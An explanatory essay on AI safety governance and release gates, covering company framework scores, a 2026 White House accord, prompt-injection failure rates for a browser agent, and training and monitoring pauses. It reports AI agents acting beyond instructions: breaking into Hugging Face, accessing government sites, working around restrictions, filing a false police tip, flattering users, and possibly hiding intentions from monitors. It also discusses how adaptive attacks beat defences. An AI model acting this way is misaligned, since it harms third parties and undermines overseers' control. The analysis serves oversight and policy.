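| Meta | 15% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% or less | 10% |
| Magic | 10% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Cohere | 7% | 10% or less | 0% |

The median governance score was 20%. A company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would have scored 75%. Governance had the widest such gap, which suggests that companies could improve a lot by adopting one another's commitments, without waiting for new research.

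The grades are based on companies' documents, so a company that ignored its good promises would still score well, and a careful company with a vague framework would score badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and add that they judged only whether a process existed on paper, not how good it was. They work at SaferAI and disclosed that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came second on governance. They graded Anthropic on its May 2025 policy, so its score doesn't reflect the trust's new powers.

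OpenAI scored 90% for a board committee that can demand reports and reverse decisions, 75% for reporting to senior managers and the board, and 0% for internal audit. On paper, its directors have strong powers and get regular reports, but its framework provides no internal auditors to tell them whether those reports are accurate.

None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, so all of them scored 0% on that criterion. Anthropic's current policy would presumably score higher, because it leaves reviewers free to publish.

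### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

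*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should oversee the work and make sure the company deals with identified issues.

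The committee is to receive reports from the teams that run the controls and from internal and external auditors. This is the accord's best feature, because directors who hear from several groups, including one from outside the company, depend much less on the chief executive than OpenAI's directors did in 2022.

The accord itself contained no dates. On 3 December the White House published a timetable, which appears in Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

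| By | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a staff team to watch over the safety of its models, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for its technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those safeguards, and try to convene independent directors to check that it is complying |

The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for setting the standards the auditor will check. The board committee may then review compliance with standards that are only days old. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the companies have promised only to "aim" for the committee meeting. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, so it could choose low ones that are easy to meet.

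Nobody can enforce the accord, which creates no new regulatory requirements but leaves open turning its measures into law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. David Sacks, one of his AI advisers, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed but told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu.

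Still, outsiders should be able to tell by February 2027 whether each company has named an auditor and whether its committee has met. They will have a harder time finding out what the auditor was allowed to see and whether the directors received its findings unedited. The timetable also sets no deadline for fixing the problems an auditor finds, and it doesn't require companies to delay a launch until they are fixed.

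## The case for fixing findings before release, and the objections

Under the White House timetable, an auditor could report a serious flaw to a company's directors in February 2027 and the product could still launch the next day. A deployment gate, which a model or product may not pass until it meets stated conditions, would prevent that. Unlike a hold, which somebody has to place, a gate stops the launch by default.

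### The parts of a gate

A gate has four parts. The condition is the result the product must achieve, such as obeying hidden text in fewer than 1% of attempts. The evidence is the test that would show this, including the model version, the test pages and the number of attempts. The judge decides whether the evidence shows that the product meets the condition, and should not be the product owner. The exception rule sets out who may let a product through anyway, on what grounds and for how long.

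Without an exception rule, people will still make exceptions, but they will make them in the last week before launch and keep no record. Companies sometimes leave the rule out because it looks like a loophole.

Several ordinary management tools look like gates but don't stop anything. Suppose the browser agent still obeys hidden text in 6% of attempts on launch day:

| Tool | Wording | What happens |
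|---|---|---|
| Checklist | "Hidden-text test completed" | The agent launches, because the team did run the test |
| Target date | "Get below 1% by launch" | The agent launches and the target moves |
| Promise to fix | "Get below 1% within 90 days" | The agent launches and the engineers start work |
| Gate | "No launch until the rate is below 1%" | The agent waits, unless someone uses the exception rule |

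### Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle

For about two decades, software companies have used security checks that can block a release. After a series of damaging worms, Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff in January 2002 to put security ahead of new features when the two conflicted. In 2004 the company required most of its products to follow a set of security steps called the Security Development Lifecycle.

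Microsoft described the gate in a 2010 guide, *Simplified Implementation of the Microsoft SDL*. At the start of a project, the team sets a "bug bar", which limits how severe the flaws in the released product may be. For example, the bar might allow no known flaws rated critical or important at release. Microsoft told teams never to relax the bar once it was set. Setting it early helps because the team doesn't yet know which flaws it will want to excuse.

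Before release, a security adviser does a final review of the team's analysis of likely attacks, the output of its testing tools, its requests for exceptions and its results against the bar. If all is well, the product passes. It can also pass with exceptions if the team logs the problems it can't yet solve, such as flaws rooted in an old design, and corrects them in the next release. If the adviser and the team can't agree, the product doesn't ship until the team meets the requirements or senior executives decide the matter.

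This gate has all four parts and gives the adviser something close to a hold that only executives can lift. Its weak point is the pass with exceptions, which lets the adviser approve moving a finding onto the roadmap.

Microsoft counted 66 vulnerabilities in Windows Vista in its first year, compared with 119 in Windows XP, which predated the lifecycle. These are the company's own counts, and the gate may account for only part of the difference because Microsoft introduced training, design reviews and better tools along with it. AI companies would also find a bug bar harder to apply. A patch usually removes a flaw from ordinary software, but a fix to an AI agent tends only to lower its failure rate, so the bar has to specify what rate is acceptable.

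### The argument for blocking a release

The argument that serious findings should block a release has four premises:

1. The people who want a fix have the most leverage before launch.
2. Roadmap dates slip.
3. Users bear the harm until the fix arrives.
4. A blocked launch draws people and money to the fix.

People often defend the claim about leverage with a poorly supported statistic, that a flaw costs 100 times as much to fix after release. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) examined 171 software projects and found no general tendency for problems to take longer to resolve when teams fixed them later.

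A better reason to fix findings before release is that the red team has more bargaining power then. Before launch, the product owner needs the finding closed and will find engineers to do it. A day after launch, the owner has what they wanted, the engineers have another product to build, and the researcher can only try to persuade them. Users also complain when a company removes a capability they rely on, though they would rarely have missed it if it had never been released.

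How much leverage the company loses depends on whether it can withdraw the product. It needs only a day or so to switch off an agent that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. The premise about leverage is therefore strongest for downloadable models, and fairly weak for an update when the previous version is ready to be restored.

### How long known flaws stay open

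There is good evidence that organisations fix flaws later than they plan to. Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, reported in its *State of Pentesting Report 2025* that three-quarters of organisations aimed to take no more than two weeks to fix the flaws its testers found, but the median fix took 67 days. Organisations eventually fixed 69% of serious findings overall but only 21% of those in generative AI applications. Part of that gap may arise because many companies build on somebody else's model and can't retrain it. Veracode, another security company, put the average time to fix a flaw at 252 days in 2025, up from 171 five years earlier. Both companies profit from concern about unfixed flaws, and neither company's figures cover the largest AI developers.

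In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into the Microsoft-hosted email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department. They had obtained a digital key that Microsoft created in 2016 to authenticate people signing in to consumer accounts. A separate flaw let the same key work on business and government accounts.

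The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, reported in April 2024 that Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. The company used to replace such keys by hand, but stopped that year after the manual process contributed to a major outage. Its plan to move the consumer system to automatic replacement was sensible, but no deadline forced anyone to finish the work, and it was still incomplete in 2023. Microsoft also had no alert to warn staff about old keys.

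The board called the intrusion "preventable" and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It thought the company had drifted away from Gates's 2002 instruction, and recommended that Microsoft's leaders consider prioritizing security improvements over new cloud features until the company had made substantial progress on security. In May 2024 Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority.

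The case is strong evidence that planned fixes get delayed, even at a company with a well-known release gate. It is weaker evidence for release gates, because the email service had been running for years and no launch depended on the new system. A company also needs deadlines with consequences for products that are already running, like the expiry dates on risk acceptances.

### Users' exposure to the GPT-4o update

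The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users shows how quickly a flaw can reach the public. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so if the model encouraged a user's doubts, the user had no reason to suspect that it had changed.

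A delay would have done those users little harm. They would have kept the earlier version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI restored on Tuesday. Blocking an update often does much less harm than blocking a new product, because the product owner loses only the improvement.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and user tests over the experts who had tried the model. OpenAI changed its launch rules to address this. It promised to let bad behaviour block a launch, and it now requires someone to explicitly approve the model's behaviour each time. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some models early.

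These rules cover the condition and the evidence, but the condition is vague, and OpenAI didn't say who decides whether it has been met or who could make an exception. Still, OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra partly over deception, which suggests that the new rules, or something like them, now affect its release decisions.

### Whether a blocked launch speeds up the fix

Anthropic's experience supports the idea that companies put more resources into safeguards when a launch depends on them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to require certain safeguards before the company could launch more capable models. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that this requirement had pushed it to develop increasingly accurate filters against requests about chemical and biological weapons, which it put into service in May 2025. The company was judging its own policy, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate,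 because it was announcing in the same post that it was dropping other requirements of this kind.

Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a software maker 90 days before it publishes the details of a flaw. Makers fixed 93% of the 376 flaws it reported under that deadline between 2019 and 2021. They took an average of 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. These were mostly large companies with good security teams, so they might have been quick without a deadline. But their product teams can't move Project Zero's date, which probably explains some of the difference from Cobalt's and Veracode's figures.

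A gate can also take engineers away from other safety work. OpenAI dealt with this in August 2026, when it paused some research until it met a higher security standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company gave safety and alignment work priority for the move to the newly secured systems.

### Counting compromised sessions

Suppose the browser agent launches on a larger scale than the risk register assumed, with a million sessions a day. If each session reads about 100 pages and one page visit in a million is hostile, about 100 sessions a day will encounter a hostile page. The agent obeys the hidden text in 6% of those sessions before the fix and 1% after it, so the fix reduces compromised sessions from roughly six a day to one.

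| Plan | Compromised sessions in the first 90 days | Sessions forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now, fix arrives on day 90 | 90 × 6 = 540 | None |
| Launch now, fix arrives on day 14 | 14 × 6 + 76 × 1 = 160 | None |
| Delay the launch 14 days for the fix | 76 × 1 = 76 | 14 million |

If the company launches now, each day the fix is late adds five compromised sessions. If the fix is promised for day 14 but arrives on day 67, Cobalt's median, the total would rise from 160 to 425.

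The delay prevents 464 compromised sessions if the fix would otherwise arrive on day 90, or one for every 30,000 sessions forgone. It prevents only 84 if the fix would actually arrive on day 14, or one for every 167,000. A product owner who reliably delivers fixes on time therefore has a much better case for launching now than one who has missed five of the last nine deadlines.

The comparison with day 90 assumes that blocking the launch gets the fix done in two weeks. If the fix takes 90 days either way, blocking the launch prevents 540 compromised sessions but forgoes 90 million sessions, which is again one prevented for every 167,000 forgone. Most of the advantage of blocking the launch in this example comes from speeding up the fix.

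The delay is still expensive. If a session saves its user a minute, and people value their time at $15 an hour, 14 million sessions are worth $3.5 million. For the delay to break even, a compromised session would have to cost about $7,500 compared with launching and fixing the problem on day 90, or about $42,000 compared with fixing it on day 14. The estimate in the risk register was $500, with a range of $100 to $2,500, so on those figures the company should launch.

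Saving 30,000 people a minute each does not compensate someone who loses their savings, and some of the victims never chose to use the agent. Attackers will also take more interest in a popular product. If one session in 1,000 encountered a hostile page, the cost at which the delay breaks even against a day-90 fix would fall to about $750. A flaw that could kill people would justify the delay even if far fewer sessions encountered such a page. But for a flaw that costs a few users a few hundred dollars each, a complete block is hard to defend if the company has a cheaper way to protect them.

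### What 300 clean attempts can show

To pass a gate set at "below 1%" with 95% confidence, the agent needs about 300 attempts in a row without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean attempts would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. If one attempt fails, the agent needs about 475 attempts in total, with no other failures.

Good products often fail this test. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% would complete 300 attempts without a failure only about 22% of the time. A larger test that allows up to 12 failures in 2,000 attempts is fairer. A 1% agent is about as unlikely to pass it, but a 0.5% agent passes about four times in five. The company should set the number of attempts and allowed failures before testing starts. It should also limit retests, because a team that kept resubmitting an unchanged 1% agent to the 300-attempt test would have an even chance of passing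 within 14 tries.

Real attackers reuse the attacks that work, but the calculation treats attacks as random draws from a fixed set. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who tries 100 different hidden texts has about a 63% chance of at least one success, if the results are independent. If one of those texts turns out to work 60% of the time and attackers put it on every hostile page, the agent, even after the fix, goes from one compromised session a day to 60.

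*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the problem in 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks tailored to each defence got through most of them more than 90% of the time. The evidence for a gate should therefore include attacks by people who know how the fix works and have had a week or two to beat it. Even then, the evidence covers only the attacks those people tried, so the company has to keep testing after launch.

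### Pressure on severity ratings

If severe findings block a launch and moderate ones don't, people will argue that a given finding is moderate. Anthropic had this concern about its old policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that declaring a model more capable could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. The company therefore had an incentive not to declare it, which could leave everyone with a misleading picture of the risk.

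Having someone outside the product line rate the severity of findings can help limit pressure to lower the ratings, as can reporting every downgrade to the board. The company can also lower the stakes of a severe rating. A product owner has less reason to fight the rating if the agent can still launch without the power to buy things than if it can't launch at all.

### Safety fixes stuck behind the gate

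A gate can also delay a release that would make people safer. Suppose the current agent obeys hidden text 10% of the time and the new version does so 6% of the time. At 100 hostile pages a day, blocking the new version for two weeks causes 56 extra compromised sessions. The exception rule should let through a release that is safer than the one it replaces, provided it adds no new powers. But the finding should keep its original deadline, because otherwise the company could ship a series of slightly safer versions and never reach 1%.

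Urgent fixes need some testing. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty software update to customers worldwide at once, crashing about 8.5 million Windows computers. Releasing it to a small group first would have limited the damage.

### Products that change every week

A final review makes less sense for AI companies, which change their products constantly, than it did for Microsoft when it shipped Windows on discs every few years. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, and concluded after the April 2025 update that there is "no such thing" as a small launch.

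Automated testing can keep up with frequent releases, which are difficult for people to review. Software can run 300 attack attempts on every new version overnight, leaving people to concentrate on changes to the model, its safeguards or what the agent is allowed to do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework takes a similar approach, covering changes such as significant new features if they make earlier safety reports out of date. Microsoft announced in 2024 that it was moving to a "continuous" version of its Security Development Lifecycle.

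Automatic tests will sometimes pass a bad version by luck, and small changes can cause problems when combined, as they did in GPT-4o. Someone should therefore test the whole product by hand every month or so, even if no single change was large enough to require it.

### Flaws with no complete fix

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully preventable. Reported attack success rates have since fallen a long way for some models, but no finite test can show that the rate is zero. A rule that required a complete fix before release might therefore block a launch indefinitely. A more realistic rule would require a low success rate and a limit on the harm a successful attack can do.

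Limited permissions are the best way to do that. The company could launch the browser agent on time but block it from sending messages or buying things until the fix passes its test. If a fifth of sessions need those abilities, the company loses 2.8 million sessions in two weeks instead of 14 million. A hijacked agent can't spend anyone's money during that time. The break-even cost against a day-90 fix falls from $7,500 to about $1,500, which is within the register's range.

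The engineers have to be thorough, because a read-only agent can still cause harm. Hidden text might make it give the user false information, or leak a password by opening a web address with the password in it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists restricted permissions as a possible safeguard against a misbehaving model, on the reasoning that a model can't cause harm without the means to do so. To guard against malicious users, it suggests giving access only to people the company has reason to trust.

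Staged release is the other main alternative to a complete block. If the company offers the agent to 1% of users for the first two weeks, it should expect about one compromised session instead of 84. With 10,000 sessions a day, the agents would encounter about 14 hostile pages, enough for a first estimate of how common such pages are in real use but far too few to measure a 1% failure rate.

A small release helps only if the company measures the right thing. OpenAI tried the flattering version of GPT-4o on a small number of users, and they liked it. A staged release of the browser agent could similarly miss hijacks if the company counted satisfied users and never searched the logs for attacks.

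### When rivals do not wait

A company that delays may send its users to a competitor. Suppose all 14 million forgone sessions go to a rival agent that obeys hidden text 10% of the time. The rival would have 140 compromised sessions, while launching immediately with a fix on day 14 would have added only 84, so the delay would make users as a whole worse off. If the rival's rate were 1%, it would have 14 compromised sessions, and the delay would help.

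So the argument works only if the rival's product is more dangerous, and the company should have to show that. Its red team can run the same 200 attempts on the rival's agent. Product owners who cite competition seldom have results from such a test. Also, some users will wait two weeks rather than switch.

Delaying a release carries higher stakes for the most capable models, because the company that waits may lose its influence over how the technology develops. Developers don't always wait for each other. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra over its hacking abilities, while Anthropic maintained that its own most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

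### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks once required the company to pause development and deployment if a model reached a given level of capability before matching safeguards were in place. Version 3.0, which replaced much of that policy on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

One reason Anthropic gave was that capability levels had been much harder to judge than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models had appeared by the time the studies finished. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for future models, citing a RAND report that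 described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

A worry about competition underlies these reasons. Anthropic argues that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, it would lose the ability to do useful safety research and the world might be no safer.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. The policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades its own progress on them, but missing one doesn't delay a launch.

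The goals have a mixed record so far. One was to develop a way of red-teaming Anthropic's systems that found more than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme did. Anthropic completed it on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Previous goals*. Another was to launch ambitious "moonshot" security research projects, and Anthropic marked it complete in April after choosing two projects and starting work. That met the goal as written, but starting a project is much easier than making a system secure.

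In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic had almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models, because it promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself whether the argument is good.

Williams and Freund also reacted negatively at first, mainly because they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without publishing as much in return. But they came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old policy had an escape clause that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. They suggested that Anthropic could still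 promise minimum staffing for its safety goals, or require the board's approval before deploying models above a certain capability.

Both suggestions are good, and board approval would partly restore a condition on release. The Roadmap is better than an ordinary product roadmap because outsiders can see when Anthropic changes a goal. But missing a goal doesn't delay or block a launch, so the Roadmap lacks the leverage that Anthropic credits with producing its weapons filters.

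Anthropic's reasons also don't apply to most red team findings. One company can't easily defend itself against the best state hackers, but it can stop its own browser agent from buying things without permission. Measuring how often the agent obeys hidden text is also far easier than measuring whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic's change is therefore a weak reason to put such a finding on a roadmap rather than fix it before release.

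Anthropic still wants some form of restraint across the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. The October version of the Roadmap includes a plan to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

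### OpenAI's clause on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception for competition to its safeguard requirement. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

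Fortune (2025) took the clause to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, and noted that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The clause is narrower than that, because it allows weaker safeguards but still requires them.

OpenAI's exception is better than most. It applies only after a rival has acted, whereas Anthropic's old escape clause could apply when a rival was merely on track to act. The public acknowledgement would also let outsiders challenge OpenAI's account of the rival's safeguards.

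The requirement to stay more protective than the rival offers less protection than it appears to. If OpenAI's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests and a careless competitor's stop 50%, OpenAI could fall to 60% and still meet the requirement. The limit on overall risk should prevent a drop that large, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has stayed within that limit. Each company could also consider the risk it adds small compared with the danger its rivals had already created, even if the added risks were large in total.

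The same result can come about less visibly, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose whenever it assesses a model's safeguards. That part of the framework does not require a public statement, so a rival's careless release could make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient without anyone invoking the clause. OpenAI could close this gap in its rewritten framework by requiring the same public acknowledgement in both places.

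Shared rules would reduce the need for such exceptions. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and prove they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They argued that careful companies would otherwise fall behind. OpenAI says its own pause in September came at "a real competitive cost".

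The proposal was to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. The proposal therefore offers one kind of evidence for a gate, but someone else would have to set the condition, choose the judge and write the rule for exceptions.

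## Gates on training and internal use

A gate at public release cannot prevent harm that a model causes earlier. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing. No launch was imminent, so the power to delay one would not have prevented the break-in. A developer whose models can act on other systems also needs gates on training, testing and internal deployment (the use of a model by the company's own staff or systems).

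### How models cause harm before release

Developers train and test some models with tools, such as the ability to run code or browse the web. These models can act without a person carrying out what they write, so a mistake in the setup can have real consequences. Much of this happens during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to score higher on tasks. If breaking out of the test environment is the quickest way to a high score, training may reward the model for doing so.

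OpenAI and Anthropic each found that their agents had acted on real systems against instructions, and Fortune (2026) reported in September that the companies' explanations were similar. Both partly blamed their training environments. Anthropic said its Mythos 5 model kept treating its surroundings as a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet. Redwood Research, one of the outside groups OpenAI brought in, thought OpenAI's agents were seeking scores rather than following a longer-term scheme. These explanations are mildly reassuring about the models' aims, but if the behaviour comes from training, it may appear then, long before anyone considers a launch.

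Internal deployment involves fewer people than a public launch but often gives the model more access. Suppose 500 people at the browser-agent company use the agent for eight weeks before launch, and each person's agent visits pages at a rate of 10,000 a year. That makes about 770,000 visits in total. If one visit in a million is to a hostile page and 6% of attacks succeed, as the risk register assumes, the chance of at least one hijack is about 1 in 20. But an agent working in an engineer's account might have access to the company's source code, and a criminal who knew that could put hidden text on pages that engineers read.

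### Three earlier gates

A company can put gates at three points before release:

| Gate | What could go wrong afterwards | What the company might require first |
|---|---|---|
| Before a training run | Thieves steal a dangerous model, or the model outgrows the company's safeguards | Secure storage and good results from smaller runs |
| Before tools or internet access | The model attacks or misuses a real system | An isolated environment that testers have tried to break out of, and live monitoring |
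| Before internal use | The model damages the company's own systems or introduces faults into later models | Red-team results and limits on what the model can reach |

Training usually starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The model takes no actions at this stage, so the main concerns are the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and what the finished model will be able to do. Reinforcement learning comes later and needs a separate check, because the model may then start using tools.

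Each of these gates needs the same parts as a launch gate, including a condition and somebody to judge whether the model meets it. Evidence for a training gate is harder to get because the model does not exist yet. The company has to extrapolate from smaller models, which may lack the ability that would make the larger one dangerous. It is also harder to find a judge, because the people with the most to gain from a training run are researchers rather than a product owner, and they may be the only people who understand it.

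### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever the models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon allowed code execution again in a more limited form, then decided case by case which work could safely resume.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in its unreleased model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. Earlier that week, OpenAI engineer Michael Dalton had told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security"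 (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra was Critical. That was sensible, because waiting until it confirmed the rating on 1 September would have left Astra under the older controls for another 25 days.

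On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed two more pauses. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, while it strengthened and red-teamed its research environments and extended its monitoring. It had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Meanwhile, it was running smaller training runs and tests to see how models behaved, check its safeguards and collect "more evidence of alignment", meaning that its models behave as intended. It did not say how much evidence would be enough.

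Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September, just over a week after Astra's release, Altman had discussed with staff whether rival developers might agree to a voluntary pause. In the week of 21 September, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, this time after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. It said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

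This second pause lasted four to five weeks. On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, after tightening security and barring internet access during frontier training (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). It is unclear whether the restart included the very large run OpenAI had paused in August.

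OpenAI's confidence in its own safeguards is a poor condition for a gate, because nobody else can tell when the company has met it. The internet ban is much better because an auditor can check whether a training environment has a route to the internet. However, even a carefully isolated system may have flaws that only a capable model finds.

### The 30-minute rule

A training run can pass every check at the start and still go wrong days later, so OpenAI added live monitoring and a rule for stopping work that looks dangerous.

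The monitoring begins with classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system finds something concerning.

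If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI's rule makes pausing the default, so a run stops while people are unsure whether it is safe. If runs normally continued during an investigation, uncertainty would have the same effect as a finding that the run was safe. Challenger's engineers faced the opposite burden of proof, because they had to show that launching was unsafe.

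The rule will sometimes stop harmless work. Suppose a company gets 100 of these alerts in a month and two are real. Staff clear 90 of the 98 false alarms in time, and pause the other eight runs along with the two dangerous ones. If each pause lasts four hours, the false alarms delay harmless runs by a total of 32 hours. If staff instead had to prove the danger before stopping anything, and could do that in half an hour for only one of the two real breaches, the other would continue, possibly on somebody else's computers.

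With half an hour to raise the alert and another half hour to assess it, an agent that makes one request a second can make 3,600 requests. OpenAI's wording also leaves it to staff to stop the run, although The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes a run as stopping if staff can't clear the alert. If nobody answers the page, the run may go on. It would be safer for software to cut the model's network access when the 30 minutes expire. Any one of the three teams should also be able to order a pause, since the research team may badly want the run to finish.

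The monitors can also miss things. Research by Anthropic and others has found that a model's written reasoning does not always show what drives its behaviour (Fortune, August 2026). Jakob Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning. The classifiers offer some extra protection because they read the model's internal activity rather than what it writes.

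OpenAI says monitoring requires extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights. If a test keeps 1,000 chips busy running the model, the monitors need the equivalent of about 200 more.

That is a lot of computing for safety work, but it is a fifth of the computing being monitored, not of OpenAI's total. The monitoring covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated one level below Critical. Since 7 August it has also covered all inference of Astra with tools. OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its computing is monitored. If the share were a tenth, monitoring would take about 2% of the total.

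### Anthropic's ban on live internet access

Anthropic placed a similar limit on its internal testing in October. On the 9th it reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

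In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Haiku 4.5 is a small model that had been on sale since October 2025, and no test for dangerous capabilities would have flagged it. A gate on internet access therefore has to depend on what a model can reach as well as how capable it is, because a rule that covers only the most powerful models will miss a weak one with a web browser and a badly designed task.

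Tests without the internet are less realistic. A browser agent has to cope with pages that load slowly, change or contain unexpected text. A model that detects a simulation may also behave differently in it. The browser-agent company could save copies of several thousand real pages and test the agent on those. It would then need a small, closely watched trial on the live web before launch, with purchases and messages blocked, because no set of copies will include everything the agent will meet.

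### What Anthropic delayed in November

On 30 November Amodei announced further restrictions in his essay on pacing the frontier. News reports disagreed about what Anthropic had delayed. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported a delay to training. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported a pause in releases. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that the six-week delay applied to the release.

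The six weeks apply to training. The essay states that Anthropic "delayed the pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks", in a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. But Anthropic had also held back releases and internal use, which explains the confusion:

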